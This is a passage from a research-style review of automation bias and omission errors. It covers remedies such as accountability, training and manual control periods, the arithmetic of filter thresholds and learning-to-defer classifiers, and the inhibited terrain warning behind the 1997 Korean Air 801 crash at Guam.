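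Dixon and colleagues found in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* that false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance, while misses seemed to reduce only reliance.

A better aid may reduce omission errors less than its own miss rate suggests, because operators rely on it more. Suppose an aid misses ten problems and the operator catches six of them, leaving four. After an improvement, the aid misses only four, but the operator now checks less and catches one. The aid's misses fall by 60%, but the problems that nobody catches fall only from four to three.

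### What a remedy would have to change

Each explanation predicts that a different change would reduce omission errors.

| Cause of the misses | What should help |
|---|---|
| Attention goes to other tasks | Less competing work, or reminders to look at the raw data |
| People look without taking in the reading | A task that makes them use the reading, such as writing it down |
| Too much trust | Accurate information about the aid's misses, or experience of them |
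| Responsibility passes to the aid | Holding a particular person accountable for unflagged problems |
| Checking costs more than it seems worth | Quicker and easier checks |
| False marks use up time | Fewer false marks, even if the aid then misses slightly more |
| A raised threshold for unflagged cases | Capacity to follow up more cases |

A remedy for one cause can leave another untouched or make it worse. Alberdi and colleagues give the example of requiring users to record a provisional decision before they see the aid's prompts. This should encourage a full search, but the extra step takes time, and a hurried user may search less. If the main problem is a raised threshold for acting, the user may search the whole image, find the suspicious area and still decide not to act on it.

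## Training, accountability and task rotation as remedies

One way to reduce omission errors is to change how the operator works without changing the automation. Researchers have tried accountability, training, reminders, a second operator and short periods of manual work, mostly in simulations of flying or process control. Several of these remedies affected one kind of error but not the other.

| Remedy | Omission errors | Commission errors |
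|---|---|---|
| Accountability for accuracy or overall performance | Fewer among students, no significant effect among pilots | Fewer among students, no significant effect among pilots |
| Training about automation bias | No significant effect | Fewer |
| Instructions or prompts to verify | No significant effect | No significant effect |
| A second person | No significant effect | No significant effect |
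| Experiencing the aid's misses in training | Fewer when the aid next missed a fault | No significant effect |
| Ten minutes of manual control | Fewer | Not tested |

### Accountability

Accountability means being ready to explain one's actions to someone. Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, distinguishes it from responsibility, which is an obligation set in advance. An operator can be responsible for a row of gauges without expecting anyone to ask how often he looked at them.

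In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick made 181 students accountable for different aspects of their work with an automated aid. Those accountable for their accuracy or overall performance made fewer errors of omission and commission, while those accountable for their speed or tracking did not improve.

This pattern suggests that the students' goals may have mattered more than accountability itself. Telling a student that she will have to justify her accuracy also tells her to aim for accuracy. Students accountable for tracking had to justify only their work with the joystick, so they had no extra reason to look at the gauges. An experiment could separate the two explanations by giving some students the same goal without making them answer for it. If the goal alone is enough, an employer could get the same benefit by telling operators that catching unflagged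 problems is part of the job. The results give no reason to expect fewer omission errors from operators who are judged by how many cases they finish in an hour.

The evidence from professionals is weaker. Mosier and colleagues also varied accountability in their 1998 experiment with airline pilots, but it made no significant difference to performance. Pilots may already expect to answer for how they fly, so an experimenter may not be able to make them feel much more accountable.

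Mosier and colleagues then found that pilots who said they had felt accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation were more likely to check it against other cues, and made fewer errors. But conscientious pilots may both feel more accountable and check more, so making other pilots feel accountable might not change how they behave. When they described their decisions, the pilots also tended to "remember" cues that they would have expected but that had never appeared. An operator who has to justify a decision afterwards could therefore honestly cite evidence that wasn't there.

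Wilkins found only two published studies of accountability in people working with automation, the one with 181 students and another by Shah and Bliss (2017). According to Wilkins, the experimenter was present as an authority figure in the earlier research, which is unlikely throughout a working day. Wilkins therefore had 40 people play a computer game with an automated partner and no authority figure present. Half expected an interview afterwards, and the other half believed nobody was collecting data.

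The two groups differed in their scores and in how many resources they shared with the partner. But people who think nobody is recording their results may try less hard than usual, so the differences may not come from expecting an interview. The game also didn't measure omission errors. Wilkins adds that nobody knows how long the effects of accountability last, because most of the experiments were short.

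### Instructions, prompts and a second person

In a second experiment with the gauge task, Skitka tested three remedies together. The 144 students worked as 48 solo operators and 48 pairs. One group learned that they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges and the map, and a second group learned that they had to check them. A third group also learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them, including by checking the gauges when the aid was silent. Half of all the students saw the word "Verify" with every instruction from the aid.

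Training about the errors reduced commission errors. Students with this training made an average of 2.59 errors out of six opportunities, compared with 3.84 for those who learned that they could check and 3.31 for those who learned that they had to check. The "Verify" prompt and the second person made no significant difference.

None of the remedies significantly changed the number of omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick report the same results in their journal article on crews.

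The timing of the reminders may explain part of this. The word "Verify" appeared only when the aid gave an instruction, so students got no reminder to check when the aid was silent. The rule that they had to check instructions didn't apply to silences either. The training about errors did cover silences, but students had to remember it with nothing on the screen to prompt them, whereas a wrong instruction gave trained students a definite moment to check.

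The experiment could have missed a modest benefit. The number of omission errors varied so much (a standard deviation of 1.81) that a difference of less than about 0.7 errors between solo operators and pairs would not have been statistically significant. But the experiment should have detected the effect of a second person who checked independently. If each member of a pair independently missed events at the overall rate of 31%, both would miss about 10% of events. Pairs would then average about 0.6 errors out of six, a drop of more than one error.

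The two students in a pair therefore don't seem to have acted as independent checks. Each may have left some of the watching to the other, as in the experiments on social loafing. The co-pilot also had 75 multiplication problems to work on. Only the pilot could press the buttons, so a co-pilot who noticed a gauge in the red had to tell the pilot within ten seconds.

Mosier and co-workers ran a parallel simulator study with professional pilots, published in 2001 as *Aircrews and Automation Bias*. According to Skitka, automation bias remained a problem there. But all the pilots flew in two-person crews, so the study can't show whether they did better than they would have alone.

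### Practice with an aid that fails

Operators can also learn from seeing the automation fail. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) tested this with 24 engineering students, later excluding one for not following instructions. The students used the life-support simulation from Manzey's other experiments, in which the aid raised an alarm when a fault occurred and then diagnosed it.

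All the students heard in training that the aid could fail and that they should check the system. Half of them trained with an aid that caught every fault. For the other half, the aid missed two of the ten faults during training. These students wrote down every fault they noticed, and the experimenter told them how well they had done after each 20-minute practice period.

The students then worked with the aid for 100 minutes. It handled the first nine faults correctly and missed the tenth. Eight of the ten students who had only heard a warning (80%) also missed that fault, compared with two of the eleven who had experienced misses in training (18%). The groups were small, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

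Students who had experienced misses also checked more while the aid was silent, opening about 19 readings a minute compared with 14. It is less clear whether the extra checking helped them, because students who caught the tenth fault had not checked significantly more than those who missed it. The group may have been too small to show such a difference, though.

When the aid also missed the thirteenth fault, the two groups did about equally well. The students who had only heard a warning now missed it 22% of the time. One miss during the test seems to have taught them about as much as the training had taught the others. They could learn from it because a fault that nobody dealt with pushed the readings far out of range. In many jobs, operators never hear about the problems that they and the automation both missed, or hear about them months later.

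The training didn't reduce commission errors. The aid misdiagnosed the last fault, and 74% of the students followed the wrong diagnosis, with almost no difference between the groups. Both groups had checked about 60% of the readings needed to verify the earlier diagnoses.

An earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hüper (2006) showed the opposite pattern. In training, some participants saw the aid give wrong diagnoses. They later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly than people who had only heard a warning, but they didn't check the system more when the aid was silent. Bahner and colleagues conclude that operators judge an aid's alarms and its diagnoses separately, and that training should include failures of both.

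It is easier to show trainees a wrong answer than a missing one. A course made up of wrong answers could make trainees more critical of what the automation reports but leave them prone to omission errors, because they would still assume that nothing is wrong when there is no alert. To prepare them for missing alerts, instructors have to include problems that the automation doesn't flag and tell trainees afterwards which ones they missed.

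Bahner and colleagues trained and tested the students on the same day, so the experiment doesn't show how long the benefit lasts. The aid also missed one fault in five during training. An operator who then works with a much more reliable aid might check it more often than is worthwhile, or gradually learn that most checks find nothing and stop checking.

### Giving the task back to the operator

In adaptive task allocation, a system moves a task between the automation and the person as conditions change. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, used it to interrupt long periods of automation. As in the 1993 flight simulation, participants had to catch the malfunctions that an automated routine missed. The malfunctions were in the engine this time, and participants caught few of them during the first 40 minutes.

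Midway through the second of three half-hour sessions, one group took over the engine task for ten minutes. In another group, only people whose monitoring had fallen below a set standard took it over. The task stayed automated for everyone else. After the automation resumed, both groups with manual control caught significantly more of its failures. The experiment ended 40 minutes after the automation resumed, so it can't show whether the benefit would last a whole shift.

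During the manual period, participants had to find every malfunction themselves. In Wickens's model of where people look, this should raise expectancy, because they see malfunctions on the engine display that no automation has reported. But the change may also have helped by breaking up a monotonous session. A control group that switched to an unrelated task for ten minutes could have tested this.

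Giving the task only to people who are monitoring poorly spares everyone else the extra work, but identifying those people requires knowing which malfunctions the automation missed. The researchers knew because they had created the malfunctions. This information usually isn't available in a workplace, so scheduling manual periods for everyone is more practical.

Moving tasks back and forth between a person and a computer can cause new errors. In Montgomery (2001), *Effects of Selected Task Performance Criteria at Initiating Adaptive Task Reallocations*, 17 students controlled the water levels in simulated reservoirs while monitoring a set of gauges, and the computer could take over the monitoring. When the computer made the switch, the students were more likely to respond to gauges that it was already handling. This problem was worst when the computer switched the task in both directions.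 The students made fewer of these errors in a second experiment, where the computer signalled when to switch and they made the switch themselves.

Responding to a gauge that the computer already handles is mostly wasted effort. The opposite mistake could be much more serious, because an operator who doesn't realize that a task has returned to manual control may wait for alarms that won't sound.

Montgomery's computer also gave the gauges to the automation when a student's performance fell, whereas the 1996 experiment returned the engine task to people who were monitoring poorly. Automating a task for a struggling operator can relieve an overload, but it also increases how long the operator relies on the automation.

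### Fictional threats in airport X-ray screening

Weapons and bombs are rare in passengers' bags, so airport screeners get little practice at finding them. In threat image projection, software inserts a picture of a threat into the X-ray image of a real bag during normal work. After the screener decides, a message reveals that the threat was fictional and whether the screener caught it.

This combines features of several other remedies. Screeners see more threats, find out about their misses, and know that a supervisor may see their results. They also practice throughout their careers, while participants in the laboratory experiments had a single session. But if screeners improve, it is hard to tell which feature was responsible.

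The method helps with rare threats even when screeners search every image without an aid, and it was not originally a remedy for automation bias. If a detector also marks suspicious objects, the method's effect on omission errors depends on whether the detector marks the fictional threats too. A screener who only ever sees marked threats would come to assume that unmarked bags are safe, so the software has to leave some of the fictional threats unmarked.

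### Tests with AI tools

Much of the research on AI tools concerns commission errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites evidence from systems that don't use AI that people overlook what an automated system fails to flag. The report's evidence on AI comes from highly automated tasks and from assisted decisions such as medical diagnosis.

Measures of automation bias can also miss omission errors. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathology, describes a proposal to count the cases in which a person makes a correct judgment and then abandons it because of wrong output from the system. This isolates the system's influence well, but the person examines the case before seeing the output, so the measure can't detect someone searching less carefully because an aid is present.

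*Bias in the Loop*, a paper in the Harvard Data Science Review, tested remedies for commission errors. Its 2,784 participants checked figures that an AI had extracted from companies' reports on greenhouse gas emissions, and either accepted each figure or flagged it as wrong. Some participants could earn a bonus for high accuracy. Separately, the AI's suggestions in the first three tables all contained errors for some participants and were all correct for others. Neither the bonus nor the early errors had a meaningful effect on performance.

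This seems to conflict with the life-support experiments, in which experiencing failures helped. One possible explanation is that people can learn from an early error only if they notice it. Bahner and colleagues made sure trainees knew about the misses, whereas someone who unknowingly accepts a wrong figure may come away with more confidence in the AI.

Participants in *Bias in the Loop* who had to type in the correct value whenever they flagged an error made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong suggestions than the others. Omission errors could increase in the same way if operators have to fill in a form to report a problem that the software didn't flag, but don't have to do anything to leave the case alone. Participants' attitudes to AI predicted their performance better than any other factor, and sceptics found more errors. An employer could use this finding to choose reviewers,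 but it doesn't show that making someone more sceptical would improve their work.

In a test with an AI hiring tool described in BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work*, stressing that users were responsible for the final decision also did not help. Showing them ratings on several factors instead of one overall score did. Under Wilkins's distinction, the reminder concerned responsibility, not accountability, because users can be responsible for a decision without expecting to explain it.

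*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found that its sample from the US Military Academy at West Point was less prone to automation bias than the general public, and credits training and familiarity. But the academy selects its students, who also differ from the public in age and education. To show that the training was responsible, researchers would need to compare similar people with and without it.

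### When the operator can't see the case

All these remedies work only if the operator can look at something the automation didn't flag, whether a gauge, a reading or a bag. A filter makes that impossible. In the mammogram example, better training, accountability or a second reader could help radiologists find more of the cancers in the 278 images they receive, but could not help them find any of the 20 cancers in the withheld images.

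Ten minutes of manual reading would help only if someone turned the filter off, and it would reveal only the cancers in the images the radiologists read in that time.

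## How a filter's threshold fixes the misses in advance

How many problems people and automation miss together depends on three rates. Let $s$ be the automation's sensitivity, $h$ the chance that the person catches a problem that the automation has flagged, and $r$ the chance that the person catches one that it has not flagged. A problem gets through if the automation flags it and the person dismisses it, or if neither of them finds it. The share of problems missed is therefore

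$$M = s(1-h) + (1-s)(1-r).$$

Complacency lowers $r$, but a filter sets it to zero by design, which shortens the formula to $M = 1 - sh$. The share missed then can't fall below $1-s$, and the threshold determines $s$.

In *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003) used an equation of the same form for mammography software. They point out that even if the software flagged every cancer, the readers would still miss a share $1-h$ of them.

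The formula is illustrative. It treats the three rates as fixed, but in practice they vary with the case, the reader and the workload.

### A worked example

Suppose software screens 1,000,000 cases, of which 1,000 are real problems. It flags 95% of the problems (its sensitivity) and 4% of the other cases. That makes 950 problems and 39,960 other cases, or 40,910 flagged cases in all. Human readers catch 90% of the flagged problems.

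| Design | Cases people read | Flagged problems missed | Unflagged problems missed | Total missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter ($r = 0$) | 40,910 | 95 | 50 | 145 |
| Prompting aid, $r = 0.4$ | 1,000,000 | 95 | 30 | 125 |
| Prompting aid, $r = 0.8$ | 1,000,000 | 95 | 10 | 105 |

The filter misses the most problems, but it saves a lot of work. If each case takes a minute to read, the prompting aid requires about 16,700 hours of reading and the filter about 680. With $r = 0.8$, the prompting aid catches 40 more problems than the filter, which works out to about 400 extra hours of reading for each additional problem caught. With $r = 0.4$, it catches 20 more, at about 800 extra hours each.

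Even $r = 0.4$ may be optimistic, because people tend to miss more targets when targets are rare, and only about one in 19,000 unflagged cases is a problem.

The filter's owner could also use some of the saved time on the flagged cases. If readers caught 94.2% of the flagged problems instead of 90%, the filter would result in no more misses than the better of the two prompting aids. A second reading of every flagged case would take another 680 hours. If the two readers missed problems independently, total misses would fall to about 60, although Skitka's experiment with pairs gives reason to doubt that their misses would be independent.

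*The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (Raghu, Blumer and colleagues, 2019) provides evidence for this use of saved time, based on photographs of the retina that doctors check for an eye disease caused by diabetes. Doctors had an error rate of about 5.5% and an algorithm about 4%. Giving the algorithm some of the photographs and concentrating the doctors' effort on the rest reduced the rate to about 3.5%. The algorithm made no errors on roughly 40% of the photographs, so doctors couldn't have improved the results there. The error rates combine misses and false alarms, so they don't show how many cases of disease this division of work missed.

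### Easy and difficult problems

The formula can mislead if $r$ is measured on the wrong cases. Problems that the automation misses may be hard for people too, so a reader who catches 80% of all problems may catch a much smaller share of these.

Strigini and colleagues illustrate this with invented but realistic figures for two kinds of cancer.

| | Easy cancers | Difficult cancers |
|---|---|---|
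| Share of cancers in ordinary screening | 90% | 10% |
| Software misses | 7% | 41% |
| Readers miss, if the software flagged the cancer | 14% | 40% |
| Readers miss, if it did not | 18% | 90% |

Difficult cancers are a tenth of all cancers here but about 39% of those the software misses. Averaged over both kinds, readers catch 84% of flagged cancers and 54% of unflagged ones. Part of that gap exists because a larger share of the unflagged cancers are difficult, not because readers rely on the software.

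In this example, readers using the software miss 18.9% of cancers in ordinary screening. They miss 23.5% in a trial where difficult cancers make up 20% of the total, although neither the software nor the readers have changed.

Strigini and colleagues then find that improving the software helps more on difficult cancers than on easy ones. Cutting its misses tenfold on difficult cancers lowers the total from 18.9% to 17.1%. The same improvement on easy cancers lowers it only to 18.7%, because readers catch most of those anyway.

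The priority reverses when the software is used as a filter. If it withheld every image that it didn't flag, the same figures would give a total miss rate of 24.5%. A tenfold improvement on easy cancers would reduce this to 19.6%, while the same improvement on difficult cancers would reduce it only to 22.3%. Readers can no longer catch the easy cancers that the software misses, and these outnumber the difficult ones. A developer who tuned the software as a prompting aid may therefore have focused on the wrong cancers for a filter.

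### Choosing the threshold

Whoever sets the threshold decides how unlikely a problem must be before the filter clears a case. Suppose a case has probability $p$ of being a problem, a miss costs $C$ and a review costs $c$. Clearing the case costs $pC$ on average. Reviewing it costs $c$, plus $p(1-h)C$ for the chance that the reviewer misses the problem. Review is the cheaper choice when

$$p \times h \times C > c, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p > \frac{c}{hC}.$$

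*Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) gives the simplest version, in which review always prevents the loss. A case with a 30% chance of being faulty should then go to review if the review costs 20% of that loss, but not if it costs 40%.

The rule changes if reviewers can also introduce errors. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) assumes that a reviewed entry has some fixed chance of being wrong afterwards. If that chance is 1%, reviewing an entry with a 0.5% chance of error does more harm than good, even if the review is free.

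Many organizations never put a price on a miss. They have enough staff for a certain number of reviews, and the threshold goes wherever that number runs out. But the threshold still implies a price. If a review costs \$1, reviewers catch 90% of flagged problems and the cut-off is at $p = 0.1\%$, the implied cost of a miss is

$$C = \frac{c}{hp} = \frac{\$1}{0.9 \times 0.001} \approx \$1{,}111.$$

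If staff cuts lead the organization to raise the cut-off to 0.5%, the implied price of a miss falls to about \$222. The harm from a miss hasn't changed, but the organization now acts as if it were a fifth as large. Anyone who thinks a miss costs much more than the implied price has a reason to pay for more reviews.

The price applies to cases at the cut-off, where the cost per catch can differ greatly from the average. In the worked example, reviewers read 40,910 cases and catch 855 problems, so at \$1 a review each catch costs about \$48 on average. If the cut-off is at 0.1%, each catch there costs \$1,111. Reading all the cleared cases, with $r = 0.8$, would cost about \$24,000 per catch. Neither average describes the cases that a small change in the threshold would affect, so the \$48 figure could wrongly make a lower threshold look like a bargain, and the \$24,000 figure could wrongly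 make it look like a waste.

Some systems have two thresholds. In *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026), software clears cases that score below the lower threshold, acts on those above the upper one and sends the rest to people. To get the most decisions right with a fixed number of reviews, people should review the cases with scores closest to 50%.

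A filter tuned for overall accuracy treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. If a miss is instead 33 times as bad, the cases most worth reviewing are those with about a 3% chance of being a real problem, because clearing them and acting on them automatically would do the same expected harm. The filter would clear these cases without anyone seeing them.

### How the threshold affects the people who review

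Lowering the threshold raises $s$, but it also gives people more to read, which may lower $h$. In *Systems with Human Monitors*, Sorkin and Woods (1985) analyzed this interaction with signal detection theory, which treats a detector's ability to distinguish problems from other cases separately from its threshold. They modeled a person and an automatic monitor as two detectors with partly overlapping information. Designers usually chose the threshold that worked best for the monitor alone, but Sorkin and Woods showed that this was not the best threshold for the monitor and the person together. They concluded that designers could improve performance greatly by taking the operator's workload into account.

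In the worked example, suppose a lower threshold raises sensitivity from 95% to 98% and the false alarm rate from 4% to 10%. The filter clears 20 problems instead of 50, but it sends reviewers 100,880 cases. If reviewers still catch 90% of the flagged problems, the total missed falls from 145 to 118. But the same staff have about 40% as long for each case. If their catch rate, $h$, drops below about 87%, more problems are missed than before the change, and at 80% the total rises to 216.

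Designers of warnings often face pressure to raise the threshold instead. In a chapter of Scerbo and Mouloua's *Automation Technology and Human Performance* (1999), Parasuraman and Hancock considered a collision warning for cars that detects 99.23% of impending collisions and gives a false alarm in 0.5% of other events. If one event in 1,000 is an impending collision, only about one alarm in six is true. They worried that drivers would ignore such a system and recommended choosing the threshold so that a high enough share of alarms is true.

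Parasuraman and Hancock calculated that for 80% of the alarms to be true, the detector must require far stronger evidence before it sounds. In their model, this raises its miss rate from about 0.8% to about 7%. A driver watching the road could still catch some of the additional misses, but a reviewer who sees only what the filter passes could not.

### Classifiers that defer to people

Machine-learning researchers study the same choice under the name "learning to defer". A classifier decides the cases it can handle and passes the others to a person. When it decides by itself that a case is harmless, it acts as a filter.

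Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, tested such rules on a classifier that uses weather and river flow to predict whether the Columbia River will be warm enough to harm salmon. For illustration, they weighted a missed warm day at 100, a false alarm at 3 and an expert's review at 1. If the reviewer is always right, a day that the classifier calls safe should go to review when the chance of error is above 1%, and a day that it calls warm only when the chance is above 33%.

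Expert review didn't always improve accuracy. The classifier was right on 92.7% of all test days, and on about 93% of the days that one deferral rule sent to the expert. When Yu and colleagues simulated an expert who was right 90% of the time, overall accuracy fell to 91.3%. With an expert who was right 95% of the time, it rose to 93.6%. To improve accuracy, a reviewer has to do better than the classifier on the cases sent for review, not just on average.

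These rules apply a fixed penalty for each review, but a review during a rush also delays other reviews. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026), the penalty for deferring a case therefore depends on the state of the queue. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, propose a rule for online posts that compares the expected harm of leaving a post to the AI with the delay that reviewing it would cause, estimated from the number of similar posts already waiting. Under this rule, a post that would get a review on a quiet day may not get one on a busy day, whereas a fixed threshold would keep adding posts to a queue that reviewers can't clear.

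Lykouris and Weng also found that a rule can be too short-sighted if it considers only the current post. The AI learns from reviewers' decisions, so it learns nothing from posts that nobody reviews. Their algorithm therefore also sends some posts for review because the reviewers' answers will improve later decisions.

The choice of cases can also change how well people judge them. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) had 226 people classify 150 images of galaxies as smooth or not smooth. People who saw equal numbers of each were right 75% of the time. When 90% of the images were of one kind, accuracy fell to about 65%, with errors concentrated in the more common kind. After a long run of identical answers, people seem to have expected a change and switched wrongly.

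The participants were not experts and weren't searching for a rare danger. In a filter's queue, where most cases are usually harmless, the same pattern would produce more false alarms, not more misses. But the experiment shows that $h$ can depend on what the automation sends, so a rate measured on one mix of cases may not hold for another.

### When the calculation breaks

A threshold rests on estimates from past cases, and the queue may give little sign that the incoming cases have changed. If the number of real problems in the worked example doubled to 2,000 while sensitivity and the false alarm rate stayed the same, the filter would clear 100 problems instead of 50, but the queue would grow only from 40,910 cases to 41,820. Reviewers would see about 2% more work and might not realize that the filter was missing twice as many problems.

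Sensitivity can also change. When Yu and colleagues applied their classifier to ten other river stations, it was wrong on 33.6% to 82.8% of days, depending on the station. A rule based on the classifier's confidence sent only 8.2% to 35.6% of days to review. A separate check for unfamiliar conditions sent every day at every station to review. With a perfect reviewer, that was the cheapest policy at eight of the ten stations, but it saved none of the labor the classifier was meant to save.

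The threshold rule also needs calibrated scores, meaning that about 1% of the cases with a score of 1% are problems. Suppose problems are five times as likely as the scores indicate. A filter with a nominal cut-off of 0.1% then clears cases with a real probability of up to 0.5%, and the implied cost of a miss is \$222, not \$1,111. If staffing fixes the number of reviews, this error doesn't change which cases reach reviewers, because the order of the scores is the same, but managers will underestimate how many problems are in the cases left unread.

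Better ranking doesn't solve this problem. Yu and colleagues built a separate estimator of the classifier's errors, which ranked risky days slightly better than the classifier's own confidence did. Using the estimator still cost more per day (0.567 compared with 0.416) and sent more days to review (44% compared with 31%). It had to detect error risks of around 1% after training on only 1,195 days.

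Scores can also be calibrated for the wrong thing. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* warns that high confidence in each piece of a document doesn't carry over to the whole. If software gives each of 200 words in an invoice a 99.9% chance of being correct, and its errors are independent, the invoice still has an 18% chance of containing an error. The same paper notes that good average calibration can hide poor calibration for particular groups.

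Uneven sensitivity has a similar effect. Suppose 800 of the 1,000 problems in the worked example come from one group of people, for whom the software's sensitivity is 98%, and 200 come from another, for whom it is 83%. The average is still 95%, and the filter still clears 50 problems. But 34 of them come from the second group, which has only a fifth of the problems.

Alberdi and colleagues warn that a medical aid could reduce the risk for the average patient while increasing it for patients of a certain age or ethnic group, though they did not measure this. A filter makes such a shift in risk more likely because no reader can compensate for the software's weakness. With a prompting aid and $r = 0.8$ for both groups, people and software together would miss 10.2% of the problems in the larger group and 11.7% in the smaller one. With the filter, they would miss 11.8% and 25.3%.

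## Warnings withheld from pilots and air traffic controllers

Aircraft and air traffic control systems also withhold warnings, usually when fixed conditions are met rather than when a risk score is low. An alert may stay off because the aircraft is taking off or flying below a set altitude, or because a sensor reading looks unreliable. As with other suppressed alarms, the underlying readings, such as altitude and speed, usually stay visible.

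### Why a cockpit stays silent

*Flightcrew Alerting* (US Federal Aviation Administration, 2010) advises manufacturers to inhibit an alert, meaning to prevent it from appearing, when it could distract pilots, or prompt them to react, at a dangerous moment. Manufacturers should also inhibit alerts that pilots don't need, and may replace several alerts that share a cause with a single one. For example, when an engine fails, the generator and hydraulic pump it drives also stop, and one message about the engine is more useful than three.

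Many unneeded alerts are nuisance alerts, which are inappropriate in the circumstances even though the system is working as designed. False alerts are caused by a fault in the alerting system. The FAA warns that frequent alerts of either kind add to pilots' workload and may lead them to ignore a real one.

Suppose a hydraulic pump loses pressure during take-off. A typical system would process the problem in five steps:

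1. A sensor measures the pressure, and software compares it with a limit.
2. The software checks whether the reading is valid. If not, it may show a fault flag or simply ignore the reading.
3. The software checks the phase of flight. It may hold the alert until the aircraft has climbed away, because pilots who brake at high speed over a minor fault could run off the runway.
4. The software ranks the alert against any others. Time-critical warnings, such as one about approaching terrain, come first, followed by other warnings, cautions and advisories. Only one sound should play at a time, so a less urgent alert may have to wait.
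5. The cockpit presents the alert. Warnings and cautions have to reach pilots through at least two senses, such as sight and hearing.

The alert can stop at any of these steps. If the software withholds it, the pilots see what they would see if nothing were wrong with the pump.

### The certification rule

The FAA's *14 CFR 25.1322 amendment 131* (2022) sets the US rule for alerts on large aircraft. The rule took effect in January 2011 and replaced a 1977 rule written for colored warning lights. European regulators drafted a matching rule with the FAA.

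The rule requires designers to prevent alerts that are "inappropriate or unnecessary" and to give pilots a way to suppress the sound or flashing light of a faulty alert that interferes with flying. The control must not be so easy to reach that pilots could press it by reflex, and the cockpit must clearly show that they have suppressed the alert.

The guidance recommends a similar indication when pilots manually inhibit an alert before it appears, but not when the system inhibits one automatically. Instead, the manufacturer should document analyses and tests showing that delayed or inhibited alerts don't harm safety. This spares pilots a notice about withheld alerts on every take-off, but it relies on the manufacturer to foresee when a withheld alert would matter.

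The rule applies to aircraft, not to the warning systems that air traffic controllers use on the ground.

### Korean Air flight 801

On the night of August 6, 1997, a Korean Air Boeing 747 hit high ground about three miles from Guam's airport, killing 228 of the 254 people on board. The radio beam that guides aircraft down to the runway was out of service, so the crew had to descend in steps. The captain descended too early.

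A ground-based system called minimum safe altitude warning was supposed to catch this kind of error. It alerts a controller when an aircraft is too low, or soon will be, and the controller warns the pilots. *Controlled Flight Into Terrain* (2000), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, traces the system to a 1972 crash near Miami. A controller there saw an altitude of 900 feet on his radar display, but he knew the equipment sometimes briefly showed wrong information and did not think the aircraft was in immediate danger.

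At Guam, the system originally covered a radius of 55 nautical miles around the radar. In 1993, FAA technicians prepared software that disabled the alerts within 54 miles, leaving a ring one mile wide, or 3.6% of the original area. Guam's radar facility had submitted the change, and the FAA's regional office approved it as a temporary way to reduce nuisance alarms. The FAA could not give investigators the specific reasons for the change. The NTSB's *Guam ARTS-11A MSAW Chronology* (1997) adds that no record of the agreement exists.

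The change took effect in February 1995 and was still in place when the crash happened two and a half years later. FAA evaluators noticed it in July 1995 but listed it as "informational", which required no action, because the agency had no established policy on operating the system. The evaluators didn't mention it in their next evaluation, in April 1997.

The FAA already knew that such areas could be dangerous. In 1989, a USAir jet approaching Kansas City hit transmission cables after descending too early in an area where the system's designers had inhibited warnings to reduce false alerts. The NTSB asked the FAA to keep inhibited areas as small as possible, and the FAA changed its instructions to facilities. The NTSB closed the recommendation as satisfied in January 1994, the same month the FAA delivered the new software to Guam.

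### What the crew and controllers could see

The Korean Air pilots still had instruments showing the aircraft's altitude and its distance from a radio beacon, and an approach chart giving the minimum altitude for each stage. The aircraft's ground proximity system also called out heights, and about 12 seconds before impact it announced "minimums". The NTSB calculated that a climb begun then would probably have cleared the terrain by about 450 feet. Three seconds after that callout, the first officer dismissed a "sink rate" alert. Six seconds before impact he called for the crew to abandon the landing, and the captain began to do so about two seconds later.

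The approach controller was still responsible for monitoring the flight, although the pilots were now talking to the airport tower. A radar display beside him would have shown the aircraft passing one checkpoint almost 800 feet too low. He told investigators that other duties had kept him from watching, but the recordings show no activity by him in the 21 seconds before the crash. A simpler warning system on another display was still working, but it gave a visual alert only about six seconds before impact, too late to be of much use. The tower controller had no certified radar display.

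Investigators then simulated the flight with the warning system's original settings, and the system produced an alert 64 seconds before impact. The NTSB concluded that the alert would probably have got the approach controller's attention, and that he would have had time to call the tower, which could have warned the pilots in time for them to avoid the accident. This doesn't establish that the controller, the tower and the pilots would all have acted in time. The crew had been slow to respond to the aircraft's own callouts, though a direct warning from a controller might have had more effect.

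The NTSB's probable cause, reproduced in the FAA's *KAL801 Findings* (2022), was that the captain prepared and executed the approach poorly and the other crew members failed to monitor him. The NTSB also found that the FAA contributed to the accident by intentionally inhibiting the warning system and failing to manage it adequately.

The controller's inattention may not have been an omission error in the strict sense, because he blamed other duties and didn't say he had been counting on an alarm. But inhibiting the alarm removed a safeguard that could have worked even though he wasn't watching.

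### Repairing the warning system

The FAA restored the system at Guam 17 days after the crash, with its settings adjusted to reduce false alerts. About 18 nuisance alarms a day remained. Controllers may have found them annoying, but the FAA evidently could have adjusted the system earlier instead of turning off almost all of it.

Sites other than Guam also had problems. Test flights at 23 sites revealed an inhibited area at Florence, South Carolina, that the FAA had not known about. A review also found that staff at one tower and one radar facility had entered altitudes hundreds of feet too low because they had measured height from the ground instead of from sea level. In each case, the system would have appeared to controllers to be working but could have missed an aircraft flying dangerously low.

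The alerts restored at Guam's radar facility still did not reach the airport tower. In late September 1999, an FAA representative said the tower was receiving audible alerts, but two weeks later the FAA confirmed that it was not. The equipment could sound an alert in the tower only if the radar facility transferred electronic responsibility for the aircraft, which it did not normally do. Later in October, the FAA changed the configuration so that alarms would sound in both places.

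### Air France flight 447

In the Guam case, people chose to switch off alerts in a particular area, whereas on Air France flight 447, a validity check built into the aircraft silenced a warning during the emergency.

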